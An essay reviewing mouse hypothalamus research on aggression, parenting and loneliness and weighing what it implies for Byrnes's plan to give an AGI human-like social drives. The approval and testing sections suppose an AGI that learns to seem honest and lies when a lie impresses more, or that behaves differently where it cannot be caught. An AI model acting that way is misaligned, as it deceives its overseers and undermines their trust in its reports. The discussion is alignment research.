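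The oldest test is to damage a region and see what the animal can no longer do. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* describes Philip Bard's experiments on cats in the 1920s. The cats hissed and struck out with their paws at nothing when Bard cut the forebrain off from the hypothalamus and everything behind it, but not when he cut behind the hypothalamus. Rage therefore seemed to depend on the hypothalamus but not the cortex. Later researchers destroyed smaller parts of the medial hypothalamus, and some reported less aggression while others reported more. One difficulty, according to *Aggression Unleashed*, is that a lesion also cuts nerve fibres that only pass through the region.

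Most modern experiments begin by recording neural activity. Researchers give neurons a protein that glows when they fire and watch them through a tiny microscope on the animal's head. A cheaper method collects the light from a whole group of neurons at once, but *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* points out that the average hides what individual cells are doing. After the animal dies, researchers can also stain its brain tissue for *Fos*, a gene that neurons switch on after a burst of activity. None of these methods proves that the cells cause a behavior, because a neuron that fires when a mouse attacks might be driving the attack or responding to the other mouse's squeals.

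To test whether neurons cause a behaviour, researchers switch them on or off. In optogenetics, they add a light-sensitive channel to the neurons and shine light on them through a fibre. In chemogenetics, they add a receptor for a drug that otherwise does little. If activating the neurons produces a behaviour, they can cause it, and if silencing them prevents it, the animal needs them for it. Artificial activation can still mislead, because its effect can depend on how strong it is. Hyosang Lee and colleagues (2014) found that weak light on one group of hypothalamic neurons made male mice mount others, while stronger light made them attack.

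The animal's circumstances matter too. *Social Control of Hypothalamus-Mediated Male Aggression* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports that activating similar neurons made males that lived alone attack in any social setting. When males that lived in groups were intruders in another mouse's cage, activation made them attack only if the researchers had disabled their sense for pheromones, the chemical signals that mice use to recognise each other. Testing only group-housed intruders with that sense intact might have suggested that the neurons had nothing to do with fighting.

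Researchers can use viruses to trace the connections. Some viruses fill a neuron with a fluorescent protein out to the tips of its fibres, and a modified rabies virus jumps backwards across a single synapse to label the cells that send signals to that neuron. Tracing shows where a signal could go, but not what it means. Researchers can then shine light on the fibres in one target region to test that connection alone.

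Researchers can sort neurons into types by using sequencing to see which genes each cell is using. Jeffrey Moffitt and colleagues (2018) distinguished about 70 types of neuron in the preoptic region, at the front of the mouse hypothalamus. Other laboratories can use a marker gene to target the same type and repeat an experiment. But cells of the same genetic type may have different functions.

### Parenting

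Virgin male mice often attack pups, whereas fathers gather and groom them. Zheng Wu and colleagues (2014), in Catherine Dulac's laboratory, traced this difference partly to neurons in the medial preoptic area that make the signalling molecule galanin. Virgin females normally look after pups, as fathers do, but both cared for them poorly after the researchers destroyed many of these neurons. When the researchers activated the neurons in virgin males, the males attacked less and groomed the pups.

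Johannes Kohl and colleagues (2018) then separated the neurons by where they send their fibres. Activating the fibres to the periaqueductal gray increased grooming. Activating the fibres to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, made mice more willing to climb a barrier to reach pups. Activating the fibres to the medial amygdala made mice less interested in other adults. Each target receives fibres from a mostly separate set of neurons.

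Of the three connections, only the one behind barrier-climbing looks like a reward function, since the mouse is working to get something. Grooming could be closer to a reflex, and the third connection removes a distraction. An engineer who copied parental care as a single reward for contact with the young would leave out much of the mouse's parenting circuitry.

Asterisk reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has become more optimistic about AI alignment because the maternal instinct lets a baby strongly influence a more intelligent mother. The galanin neurons, which make mice look after pups, are the nearest thing to a mechanism for this. But the experiments don't show that a mouse represents what a pup feels, or that it would care for anything that didn't trigger its pup detectors.

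### Fighting, and watching a fight

The best-known attack neurons are in a small part of the ventromedial hypothalamus called the VMHvl. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports that silencing the VMHvl stops natural attacks between male mice, and that activating it makes them attack females and inanimate objects. Electrically stimulating the medial hypothalamus also causes aggression in cats, rats, chickens and monkeys.

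In 2023 Taehong Yang and colleagues, in Nirao Shah's laboratory, reported that some VMHvl neurons also fire when a mouse watches a fight. Mirror neurons are active both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it, and Stanford Medicine (2023) described these as the first found in mice or in the hypothalamus. The observers watched through a transparent divider. According to Neuroscience News' *Scientists Discover Mirror Neurons in Mice and Find They're Tuned to Aggression*, the neurons fired only while the observer faced the fight, and stopped responding when the researchers turned off the lights. They did not respond to the sight of mice sniffing, grooming or running on a wheel.

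These neurons also contribute to fighting. When the researchers silenced the neurons, mice attacked or rattled their tails about a third as often. When the researchers activated them, males attacked other males three times as often as usual, attacked females, and threatened their own reflections.

The neurons responded even in mice that had never fought or seen a fight. This makes them weaker evidence for Byrnes's transient simulations, because a concept finder would first have to learn from the mouse's own anger. An innate visual trigger for something like rapid tumbling would explain the result better. If such a trigger exists, the hypothalamus may get more information about what others are doing from crude detectors than Byrnes's theory requires.

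A second laboratory has since seen similar activity. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) noted that Yang's team had sampled relatively few neurons. They recorded from the VMHvl while mice fought and then while the same mice watched a fight. About 70% of the neurons that contributed to a slow, persistent signal were the same in both situations. But the signal might represent the observer's own aggressive mood rather than the other mouse's behaviour. Vinograd and colleagues favour the interpretation that it represents an internal state, which a mouse could enter by either fighting or watching. If so, calling these cells "mirror neurons" implies more understanding of others than is needed to explain their activity.

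It is also unclear whether watching changes what the observer does next. *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala* (Adjei, Qasem and colleagues, 2025) states that Yang's observers did not attack more afterwards, perhaps because they had watched strangers. According to Neuroscience News, however, Yang's team didn't investigate the effect on observers. In Adjei's own experiment, 93% of males that had watched a familiar mouse attack an intruder went on to attack one themselves, compared with 33% of those whose familiar companion hadn't attacked. Watching an unfamiliar attacker had no effect unless the researchers activated certain neurons in the observer's medial amygdala at the time. Females may not have the same cells. In *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight*, by Bodemeier Loayza Careaga, the neuroscientist Nancy Padilla-Coreano, who was not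 involved in the study, suggests comparing the sexes next.

The same recordings have changed how neuroscientists think about hypothalamic cells. In the early 2010s, as The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* explains, optogenetics seemed to show that each behaviour had its own "on" switch. The persistent signal in the VMHvl is more like a dial that stays roughly where someone leaves it, which mathematicians call a line attractor. Suppose that each pulse of light adds 1 to the activity x, that pulses come every 20 seconds, and that activity fades with a time constant τ. Just after the nth pulse,

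xₙ = 1 + xₙ₋₁e^(−20/τ).

If τ is 60 seconds, the first three values are 1, 1.72 and 2.23, so the pulses add up. If τ is 5 seconds, the values are 1, 1.02 and 1.02.

Vinograd and colleagues found both patterns when they stimulated the observer's neurons after the fighting mice had gone. When they activated five slow neurons at a time, activity across the slow population built up over successive pulses and levelled off after the third. When they activated five faster neurons instead, activity fell back after each pulse. This is strong evidence that the VMHvl itself can hold a graded state, though stimulating so few cells didn't visibly change the observer's behaviour, and its head was clamped in place.

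Byrnes's friend-enemy parameter would also have to hold a graded value, so the finding makes such a parameter more believable. The timing fits less well, because he thinks people can switch from seeing someone as an enemy to seeing them as a friend within a second or two, while the VMHvl signal was still above its starting level 20 seconds after a pulse. Either another input can reset the signal quickly, or the friend-enemy parameter is somewhere else.

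### The need for company

The circuit behind loneliness, which Marblestone cites in support of Byrnes, is the closest anyone has come to reverse-engineering a social drive. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated adult female sibling mice for up to five days, reunited them and measured how much contact they had. Longer separations led to more contact, levelling off at about five days. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. The isolated mice weren't more anxious or more interested in objects, and they preferred three mice to one.

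The team recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus and found two separate populations of neurons. "Isolation neurons" were active while a mouse was alone and quickly fell silent when it had company. "Reunion neurons" did the reverse. Mice avoided a chamber where light activated their isolation neurons and preferred one where it activated their reunion neurons, so activating the first group works like a punishment and activating the second like a reward. The reunion neurons, about 80% of which are inhibitory, connect directly to the isolation neurons. Hunger and fullness have a similar arrangement, and Byrnes imagines one for "friend" and "enemy" too.

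The table shows what happened to contact-seeking when Liu's team intervened.

| Intervention | Contact-seeking |
|---|---|
| Activate isolation neurons in mice that live together | Rises |
| Silence isolation neurons | Falls |
| Activate reunion neurons after isolation | Falls |
| Silence reunion neurons during a reunion | No increase |
| Activate oxytocin neurons during isolation | Rises |
| Block oxytocin receptors during isolation | Falls |
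| Boost dopamine in the nucleus accumbens at reunion | Rises |
| Remove the vomeronasal sense for pheromones | No change |
| Temporarily dull touch before a reunion | Takes longer to subside |
| Permanently remove some touch neurons | Falls |
| Let an isolated mouse run 30 times through a cloth-lined tunnel | Falls |

Different fibres produce the different effects of isolation. Activating the fibres to the habenula, a region that processes unpleasant events, made mice avoid the place where this happened but didn't change their eating or social behaviour. Activating the fibres to the arcuate nucleus reduced only eating, which may be why isolated mice lost weight.

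Liu and colleagues don't give a formula, but a simple one reproduces the main results. Let n be the need for company, from 0 to 1. It changes by

dn/dt = (1 − n)/T₁ when alone, and dn/dt = −n/T₂ when in contact.

With T₁ at 1.5 days and T₂ at 15 minutes, n reaches 0.96 after five days alone. Ten minutes of contact then reduces it to about 0.5, and an hour reduces it to 0.02. The reward could be

r = −c × n + k × n × touch,

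where c and k are constants and "touch" is 1 during contact and 0 otherwise. The second n is there because FVB mice, the strain with the strongest response to isolation, preferred the cloth tunnel to a bare one after a day alone but not while they were living with others.

Touch seems to be the main input to the drive for social contact in mice. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider for three days sought contact as strongly afterwards as mice that had been entirely alone. Blind mice behaved like sighted ones. Cloth alone inhibited more than 90% of the 15 isolation neurons in one test and excited about 35% of the 27 reunion neurons, and a soft tunnel partly satisfies the drive. The drive can therefore work without any concept of another mouse, which makes it a much easier problem than detecting that a particular person likes you.

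The divider result is still relevant to Byrnes's predictors. A sibling's smell has always gone together with touch, so a short-term predictor should learn to treat it as a sign of company. On his account, an innate circuit would eventually override that prediction because no touch arrived, as happens with digestive enzymes when no food comes. The smell should therefore quiet the isolation neurons temporarily if his theory is right, but have no effect if only touch counts.

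Nobody knows where the brain stores n. When the researchers activated isolation neurons before a reunion, longer stimulation led to more contact after the light was off, so something outlasts the stimulation. It might be the oxytocin neurons or a change in synapses. It is also unclear why silencing reunion neurons had no clear effect. The method may have reached too few of them, or mice may have another way to register that they have had enough contact.

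The touch experiments also gave conflicting results. Mice born without some of their touch neurons sought less contact than other mice, although they should have sought more if touch simply reduces the need for it. Liu and colleagues suggest that these mice never became fully sensitive to whether they had company. C57 mice, a common laboratory strain, also showed no preference for cloth, so touch may matter less to them. The team didn't test males, which tend to fight or mate after isolation.

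### Comforting, rescue and rank

The medial preoptic area also seems to be involved when mice comfort each other. Ye Emily Wu and colleagues (2021) found neurons in the medial amygdala that responded differently to stressed and unstressed companions. Activating a subset of them that connects to the medial preoptic area made mice groom their companions more. This fits Fangmiao Sun's finding that circuits for pup care also drive mice to comfort adults. Evolution may have reused parental care circuits for comforting, but none of these experiments shows how the circuit detects that a companion is distressed.

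Wenjian Sun and colleagues (2025) saw mice sniff and groom an unconscious companion, then bite its mouth and pull its tongue. This opened the companion's airway and helped it recover sooner. The behaviour was stronger between familiar mice and depended on oxytocin neurons in the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus.

The compassion / spite circuit is a poor explanation for how the mice act toward an unconscious companion, because the companion shows no sign of feeling anything. The actions began after the companion had been still for a long time and stopped when it moved, so a detector for a motionless mouse would be enough to explain them. If people have a similar drive, an engineer might need to specify it separately from compassion.

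The clearest hypothalamic result on dominance comes from Stefanos Stagkourakis and colleagues (2018). They found neurons in the ventral premammillary nucleus, towards the back of the hypothalamus, that trigger attacks through one set of fibres and make aggression rewarding through another. Briefly manipulating these neurons reversed the dominance ranking between two males for weeks.

The cortex also contributes. Tingting Zhou and colleagues (2017) activated neurons in the prefrontal cortex and made low-ranking mice win contests in which two animals try to push each other out of a tube. Padilla-Coreano and colleagues (2022) helped mice win competitions for food by stimulating prefrontal cells that connect to the lateral hypothalamus. These results show how a mouse gains rank, but not whether it finds high rank rewarding in itself. They are compatible with Byrnes's view that status is not an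 innate goal, though the experiments were not designed to test it.

Mice also learn from defeat. According to The Transmitter's *Newly found hypothalamus circuits shape bullying behaviors in mice*, ten minutes of fighting can make a loser avoid the winner for days or weeks. Dayu Lin's laboratory found VMHvl cells that are active when a mouse loses but not when it wins. The same cells fire when the loser meets the winner after the fight, but not before it. Byrnes explains the effect of repeated wins with a simple counter, which couldn't distinguish one mouse from another. If the cells respond specifically to the winner, either a learned signal reaches them from elsewhere, as he would expect, or the hypothalamus learns more than he allows.

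### From mice to people

Some results don't carry over from one strain of mouse to another. *Neuroendocrine regulation of female aggression* describes an experiment in which activating a group of VMHvl neurons increased aggression in virgin Swiss females but made virgin C57 females mount instead. Once the C57 females were nursing pups, activation increased aggression in them too.

Mouse findings may also not carry over to humans because mice identify each other largely by smell. Their vomeronasal organ detects many pheromones, and it depends on *Trpc2*, a gene that no longer works in humans. Circuits that rely on this organ are unlikely to work the same way in humans. Liu's circuit doesn't depend on it, since mice without *Trpc2* still became lonely and recovered normally. Yang's observer mice relied on sight.

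Comparing species can help, and Marblestone proposes studying the steering circuits of related animals with different social instincts. Such work needs care, as research on prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, has shown. Drug experiments had suggested for decades that pair bonds depend on the oxytocin receptor, but when Kristen Berendzen and colleagues (2023) bred prairie voles without the receptor, the voles still formed pairs.

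Cell atlases are the most detailed source for humans. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues (2023) analysed more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 parts of the adult human brain and sorted them into over 3,000 groups. John Tadross and colleagues (2025) mapped more than 430,000 cells from the human hypothalamus. Researchers can search these atlases for human counterparts of the isolation neurons. A match in gene activity would make a shared function more likely, but researchers can't tell from a dead brain's cells what made them fire.

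Damage to the human hypothalamus is rarely confined to one group of cells. Alexander Reeves and Fred Plum (1969) described a young woman with a tumour in the ventromedial hypothalamus who ate enormously and attacked people. But silencing part of the same region stops male mice from attacking. The tumour may have destroyed cells that restrain aggression or irritated cells that cause it, and we can't tell which from this case.

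Surgeons have also stimulated the human hypothalamus with electrodes. Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues (2002) reported that a patient with Parkinson's disease suddenly became aggressive when they stimulated the rear inner part of the hypothalamus during an operation. Angelo Franzini and colleagues later used continuous stimulation of a similar area to reduce violent outbursts in a few patients whom drugs hadn't helped. This is good evidence that the human hypothalamus affects aggression. But the current also spreads to neighbouring cells and passing fibres, so these cases don't show which cell types are responsible.

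Even 7-tesla scanners usually resolve brain activity only to about a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of brain contains thousands of neurons. If human isolation and reunion neurons are as close together as they are in mice, a scan would combine their opposite signals and might show nothing.

Scans can still test a drive as a whole. Livia Tomova and colleagues (2020) had 40 people spend ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another. After isolation, a dopamine-rich part of the midbrain responded more to pictures of people socialising, much as it responded to pictures of food after fasting. So the comparison with hunger seems to hold for humans. It is less clear whether people satisfy the need through touch, since a phone call can make someone feel less lonely.

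The human evidence is reasonable for aggression and for a need for company, but no human study has identified cells that respond to what another person seems to feel and turn that into a reward.

### What a complete wiring diagram would add

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a brain and every synapse between them. To make one, researchers usually cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and have software trace each fibre from slice to slice. The largest finished map of an adult brain that shows individual synapses is of a fruit fly. An international group published it in 2024, and it contains about 140,000 neurons.

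Byrnes's theory requires the brain to have many separate teaching signals. Fly brains have signals of this sort, which gives the theory some support. According to Asterisk, flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre.

A mouse brain is much harder to map. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The images took up about 1.6 petabytes. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so imaging it at the same resolution would produce about 800 petabytes. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health announced $150 million for projects to improve the methods, one of which aims to map about 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus.

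Mapping a whole mouse brain with established methods is estimated to cost billions of dollars, largely because people have to correct the software's mistakes. E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, hopes to cut the cost to about $100 million by giving each neuron a molecular barcode that makes it easier to trace. Byrnes thinks a full mouse connectome is years away rather than decades, and that with enough money even a human one could come well before AGI. The claim about a human connectome is much bolder, since a human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's.

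A map of the hypothalamus and its connections would be enough to start with for his theory, and would cost far less. It could show whether predictors in the striatum and amygdala connect to the right hypothalamic groups, and whether a teaching signal returns to the same predictors through the edge of the ventral tegmental area, as he expects. It could also reveal pairs of groups that inhibit each other. If a connection is missing from the map, that is evidence against any theory that requires it, but finding the connection wouldn't establish what it does. Researchers would need maps of several brains to see which connections recur and might therefore be innate.

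Wiring alone doesn't determine what a circuit does. Researchers have had a nearly complete wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. When Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated its neurons one at a time and recorded the rest, the responses often differed from those predicted from the map, partly because neurons also release signals that drift to cells they don't touch. Oxytocin can act this way, so a wiring map could miss part of Liu's circuit.

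The VMHvl has a similar problem. Vinograd's computer models reproduced the persistent signal best when the neurons had dense connections and a slow-acting transmitter. A connectome would show the density, but determining the transmitter's speed would require gene data and recordings. With fast transmission, the signal might fade much sooner after a fight, even with the same wiring.

### Starting from a face detector

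A more direct way to search for the social attention reflex would be to test a face detector's targets one by one, as Byrnes suggests. He thinks the reflex could be in the medial preoptic area, elsewhere in the hypothalamus or, less probably, elsewhere in the Steering Subsystem. When he renamed the mechanism a reflex in April 2026, he withdrew an earlier hint that it was more likely to be in the medial hypothalamus than the lateral. He thought a fast reflex was more typical of lateral areas, but he says he is guessing.

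A candidate would have to fire in short bursts when the animal notices another of its kind, whether by sight, sound or touch, and come to respond to a cue that reliably signals a companion. Silencing it should weaken the animal's social reactions without affecting its reactions to food or predators. Activating it should shift the animal's attention from its own body to its surroundings. Liu's reunion neurons are in the right area, but their activity seems to track whether a mouse has company rather than each moment it notices another mouse.

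The number of routes to check could grow quickly. If the detector connects to 20 regions with five cell types each, there are 100 candidates. If the signal passes through one of those cell types first, and each of them also connects to 20 regions with five types each, there could be up to 10,000 routes. Recording from many regions at once while an animal notices a companion would shorten the list before researchers began switching cells on and off.

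Choosing an animal to study is also difficult. The best recordings of face-detecting neurons in the superior colliculus come from macaques, where it is harder to target one cell type. Genetic tools are available for mice, but mice rely on smell and touch, so the search would probably have to begin with a different detector. Liu's team instead started in the hypothalamus, found cells whose activity followed the drive, and traced their connections outwards to touch and reward.

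The same approach might work for the compassion / spite circuit. Researchers could record from the hypothalamus while a mouse watches a companion and then a rival in mild pain, and look for cells whose response reverses between the two. They could estimate the arousal term from the locus coeruleus, whose activity can rise and fall within half a second, or more roughly from pupil size. If a companion's pain and a rival's relief activate the same cells, and mice avoid a chamber where light activates those cells, the cells would be a serious candidate for the circuit's output.

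## Writing a specification that an engineer could use

A specification of a social drive succeeds if an engineer who has never heard of the theory can build the drive from it and an independent tester can tell whether it works. Finding the neurons behind the drive would not by itself enable anyone to build it. An explanation of sympathy can also succeed without meeting this standard, because it only has to help a reader understand why a friend's pain is unpleasant.

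"Mice need company, and the need grows while they are alone" is an explanation, but an engineer would also have to know how fast the need grows, whether a soft cloth counts as company, and how much food a lonely mouse should give up for a minute of contact.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he would like to have a worked-out plan with a list of its assumptions and a way to test each one, but that his ideas are still very far short of that. He has never claimed to have written a specification, so readers have to infer what one would contain from what his circuits would need in order to run.

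### What it has to contain

The specification would start by listing the triggers and how often each may fail. The tolerable error rate depends on what the trigger does. Errors that hardly matter when a trigger turns a camera are much worse when it helps decide rewards, because the system will learn to seek out whatever sets the trigger off by mistake.

The specification then defines the internal variables, with the range of each and what its end points mean, and the logic that connects them. The logic has to cover awkward combinations, such as when a bully frightens your friend and so triggers your own drive to be feared.

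The gains determine how strong each drive is relative to the others. The gain on sympathy may be the most dangerous number in the specification. Byrnes argues that an AGI with an arbitrarily strong Sympathy Reward would pursue human pleasure ruthlessly, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, and that an arbitrarily weak one would make no difference. He infers that a useful range should lie in between, but concedes that the argument isn't airtight and that he doesn't know where the range is.

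The right gain could also depend on how many people the system can think about at once. Suppose the system loses 1 unit of reward for breaking a norm and gets 0.001 for each person this pleases. It won't break the norm to please one person, but if it adds up the feelings of a million people, it would get 1,000 units for doing so. Human brains may avoid this problem because people can't picture a million faces. An engineer would have to decide whether the system should add up people's feelings, average them, or consider people one at a time.

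Time constants determine how long each signal lasts. The specification also has to state which predictors learn, when, and from what signal. If the brain stops a concept finder from learning only by weakening cortical activity, as Byrnes thinks possible, a little learning might still get through while its owner thinks about somebody else. This could decide whether sympathy lasts. Suppose the concept finder learns at a rate of 0.1 from the system's own pleasure, and at 0.001 when the system notices a pleased person while feeling nothing itself. If it notices n such people for every pleasure of its own, the connection w settles where

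0.1(1 − w) = 0.001nw, so w = 1 ÷ (1 + n/100).

With n at 10, w is 0.91. An AGI that talks to many customers and rarely feels anything itself might have an n of 1,000. The same code would then give a w of 0.09, and the AGI would hardly register anyone's pleasure.

The parts also have to develop in the right order. In a comment under *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes the order for pleasure. The system must first learn from its own pleasure and smiles, and only then can somebody else's smile produce a useful output. If the gate opened before this learning, the drive would reward noise.

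Some of the necessary experiences, such as smiling, are easy to overlook because every child has them. An engineer would have to supply equivalents or show that the system can do without them.

Byrnes also thinks that people differ largely because their innate drives and reflexes vary in strength. Since some people make the world better and others make it worse, a specification needs to state which strengths tend to produce which kind of adult. He plans to look for answers in personality research.

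Finally, the specification needs acceptance tests. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it ignores a suffering person less than once in 10,000 times therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for situations like those in the trials. Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to be dishonest, an image of getting caught comes to mind. An AGI far more capable than the people around it might be in situations where getting caught is inconceivable, and those are the hardest situations to stage convincingly. He thinks good motives can survive such an imbalance of power, but only if the designers set up the system correctly.

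### The form filled in for sympathy

In this table, "measured" means somebody has recorded the property in people or animals. "Inferred" means it follows from Byrnes's theory or from indirect evidence, and "unknown" means nobody has a figure or a worked-out answer.

| Part | Entry for sympathy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: face | Filter in or near the superior colliculus; 80% accuracy at 60 milliseconds in adult macaques | Measured |
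| Trigger: touch | C-tactile fibres, which respond best to stroking at 1 to 10 centimetres a second | Measured |
| Trigger: voice | Harmonic, voice-like sound | Inferred |
| Trigger: thought of an absent person | Short-term predictor trained by the social attention reflex | Inferred |
| Tolerated misses and false alarms | No figure | Unknown |
| Variable: the other person's apparent pleasure, p | Runs from displeasure to pleasure; comes from a concept finder | Inferred |
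| Variable: friend-enemy value, f | Runs from "attack" to "on the same team" | Inferred |
| What sets f | Partly whether thoughts of the person feel good; otherwise no account | Unknown |
| Variable: jump in arousal, a | Can rise and fall within half a second | Measured |
| Logic: gate | p counts only while the social attention reflex is active | Inferred |
| Logic: combination | f × a × p, or something similar | Inferred |
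| Gain against other rewards | No figure | Unknown |
| Arousal level that overwhelms | No figure | Unknown |
| Time for which the gate stays open | A fraction of a second | Inferred |
| Learning: concept finder | Learns from one's own pleasure and displeasure while attending to one's own body | Inferred |
| Learning rate, and any change with age | No figure | Unknown |
| Developmental order | Own feelings, then their outward signs, then other people | Inferred |
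| Necessary experiences | Some company; no account of how much or what kind | Unknown |
| Settings that vary between people | Sensitivity of the reflex, size of the arousal jump, reaction to eye contact | Inferred |
| Spread of those settings | No figure | Unknown |
| Tests of acceptance | None agreed | Unknown |

Only three of the 21 entries are based on measurements, and all three concern inputs. Nobody has shown that the macaque's face filter is connected to sympathy, or measured how the inputs combine into a reward. The inferred entries may change, as the gate has changed since *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?*.

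An engineer could choose an error rate without knowing the human one, and wouldn't need to know whether the friend-enemy cells are in the medial or the lateral hypothalamus. The more serious gaps are the gain, the origin of f and the necessary experiences, none of which has been determined in humans.

### Three ways to label feelings

In the July 2026 notes, Byrnes lists three things that would have to carry over from brains to a machine. The AGI must have labelled concepts of human feelings, it must use them when it notices or thinks about people, and its thoughts about people must trigger the drives.

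One way to get the labels is to give the AGI emotions of its own, a method that already works in human brains if Byrnes is right. A concept finder would then learn the labels from the machine's own innate signals, so no programmer would have to search for the concepts. The labels could also update as the concepts changed, as long as the system kept having feelings.

But the programmers would have to know which emotions to build and how they behave, and nobody has a detailed model of how human emotions and moods work. Byrnes thinks a complete human connectome and a lot of work interpreting it might provide one. We have pieces of a model now, but he doesn't know whether they would be enough. He thinks such a model would also help the other two methods.

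Another way is to let the AGI watch people, for example on YouTube, until it forms concepts that help it predict them. The programmers would then find the concepts for feelings inside the system and label them. Work on language models makes this more believable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), Ala Tak and colleagues found that several models represent emotions in particular regions of the network. When they altered the models' representations of how a character judges a situation, the emotions the models inferred changed roughly as psychological theory predicts.

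Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" or "calm", and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. The vector for emotion e was

vₑ = mₑ − m,

where mₑ is the average activity for stories about that emotion and m is the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text.

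The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. The vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

The vectors also affected what the model did. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to the model's activations while it read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, this would turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce an even choice to about 15%. So a label found this way can refer to something the network uses.

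*How emotions affect LLMs*, from the Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, points out that studying LLMs has another advantage, because all their parts and interactions are visible. Neuroscientists would need far more than a connectome to see a brain this completely.

However, the vectors represent whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, and don't persistently track the feelings of any particular person or character, including the AI assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues think the model determines who feels what from earlier parts of the conversation. A vector for "pleased" would therefore give the engineer only part of the signal Byrnes needs, and something like his gate would still have to indicate that the pleasure is Zoe's.

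The study also leaves doubts about whether such labels would be good enough for a reward function. The model wrote the stories that defined the emotions, so the vectors reflect the model's own concept of "guilty" or "proud", and the researchers think some accidental features of the stories probably remain. A small error like this matters little in a measurement, but a capable system would have a reason to find and exploit it in a reward function. The network was fixed while the researchers studied it, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep learning, and its concepts might stop matching their labels.

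The remaining option is to build the feeling-concepts by hand, which resembles what many evolutionary psychologists think the genome does. Every concept would have a known place from the start, where a tester could inspect it. Byrnes suspects that the idea is incoherent. A concept labelled "embarrassment" is useless until the system learns to connect it to blushing, dropped trays and the silence after a bad joke. A programmer could perhaps reserve a place for each concept and train the connections from labelled examples, but the system would still have to learn most of each concept.

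Byrnes currently leans towards finding the concepts with interpretability tools. He hasn't settled whether the AGI could acquire all the motives he wants without having human-like emotions itself.

### Meeting people and being judged by them

An AGI with perfectly labelled concepts of feelings could still go a whole day without using them. Byrnes sees no plausible alternative to copying the brain here, with detectors that make the system attend to a person and think about how that person feels. He would also make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding in itself, because otherwise the system might avoid unpleasant sympathy by ignoring everyone.

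The detectors are the easy part, because engineers can already train programs to recognise faces and speech. They don't have to rely on crude cues such as dark blobs on a pale oval.

An AGI could learn sympathy from videos, but to learn to want approval it needs people who react to what it does, and the people in videos aren't thinking about it. Byrnes suggests ordinary conversation, in which someone asks the AGI to solve a problem and says "great!" when it succeeds. The programmers could choose whose approval counts by adding a program that recognises particular people.

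Choosing the judge doesn't determine what the AGI learns from the judgements. Suppose the programmers choose a man called Hugh, who values honesty. He will approve of answers that please him, some of which may only seem honest. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn how to make a good impression, because appearing honest is easier to learn than being honest. It would then lie whenever a lie made a better impression.

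Byrnes hopes to counter this with another innate drive, a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding. In his analogy, Bob loves the taste of wine, finds other wine lovers exciting and comes to admire them, so Approval Reward makes him proud to be a wine lover too. An AGI that hated confusion might likewise come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes's main evidence is his own temperament, and he is vague about parts of the mechanism. He also acknowledges that such an indirect route to honesty may not survive large changes in the AGI's power or knowledge. With this added drive, a specification for approval would need a second form for curiosity and a gain that relates the two.

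### Who counts as a person

The same detectors help to determine whom the AGI cares about. If the detectors miss some people, the AGI may be as indifferent to them as most of us are to bacteria. It may also spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if the detectors respond too readily.

An engineer can trade one error for the other. Suppose a detector estimates the probability q that it is looking at a person. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, the expected cost is lowest when the drive switches on at

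q > F ÷ (F + M).

If ignoring a person is 99 times as bad as caring about a doll, the threshold is 0.01, and a teddy bear with a q of 0.02 will get sympathy. Measuring the human brain can't determine how bad each error is (F and M), because that depends on what the designers value.

Byrnes would tune the detectors to respond to people but not animals, although people's own detectors seem to respond to charismatic animals. He expects the AGI to treat animals well because people want that. But he adds that people mostly want it "when it's costless", and an AGI built this way would have no sympathy of its own for animals when treating them well requires a sacrifice.

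Even a well-chosen threshold wouldn't fix the boundary permanently. Byrnes gives the example of people who regard bees as automatons, but begin to care about them after reading a blog post or seeing their friends start to care. He also speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults before a cultural change in the Near East between about 1300 and 800 BC. This would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, much the same innate detectors have produced very different boundaries, so testers would have to check the trained system as well as the detector.

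### Leaving out spite

Byrnes thinks an AGI could do without the two hostile rewards, schadenfreude and provocation. The simplest way to leave them out is to keep the friend-enemy value always positive. He thinks sympathy for victims and ordinary planning should be enough to make such a machine still oppose bullies.

He also sees no use for the separate circuits behind play, lust, loneliness and the drive to be feared. He thinks the engineering principles behind love, which people sometimes say AGIs must feel for humanity, are not interestingly different from those behind Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

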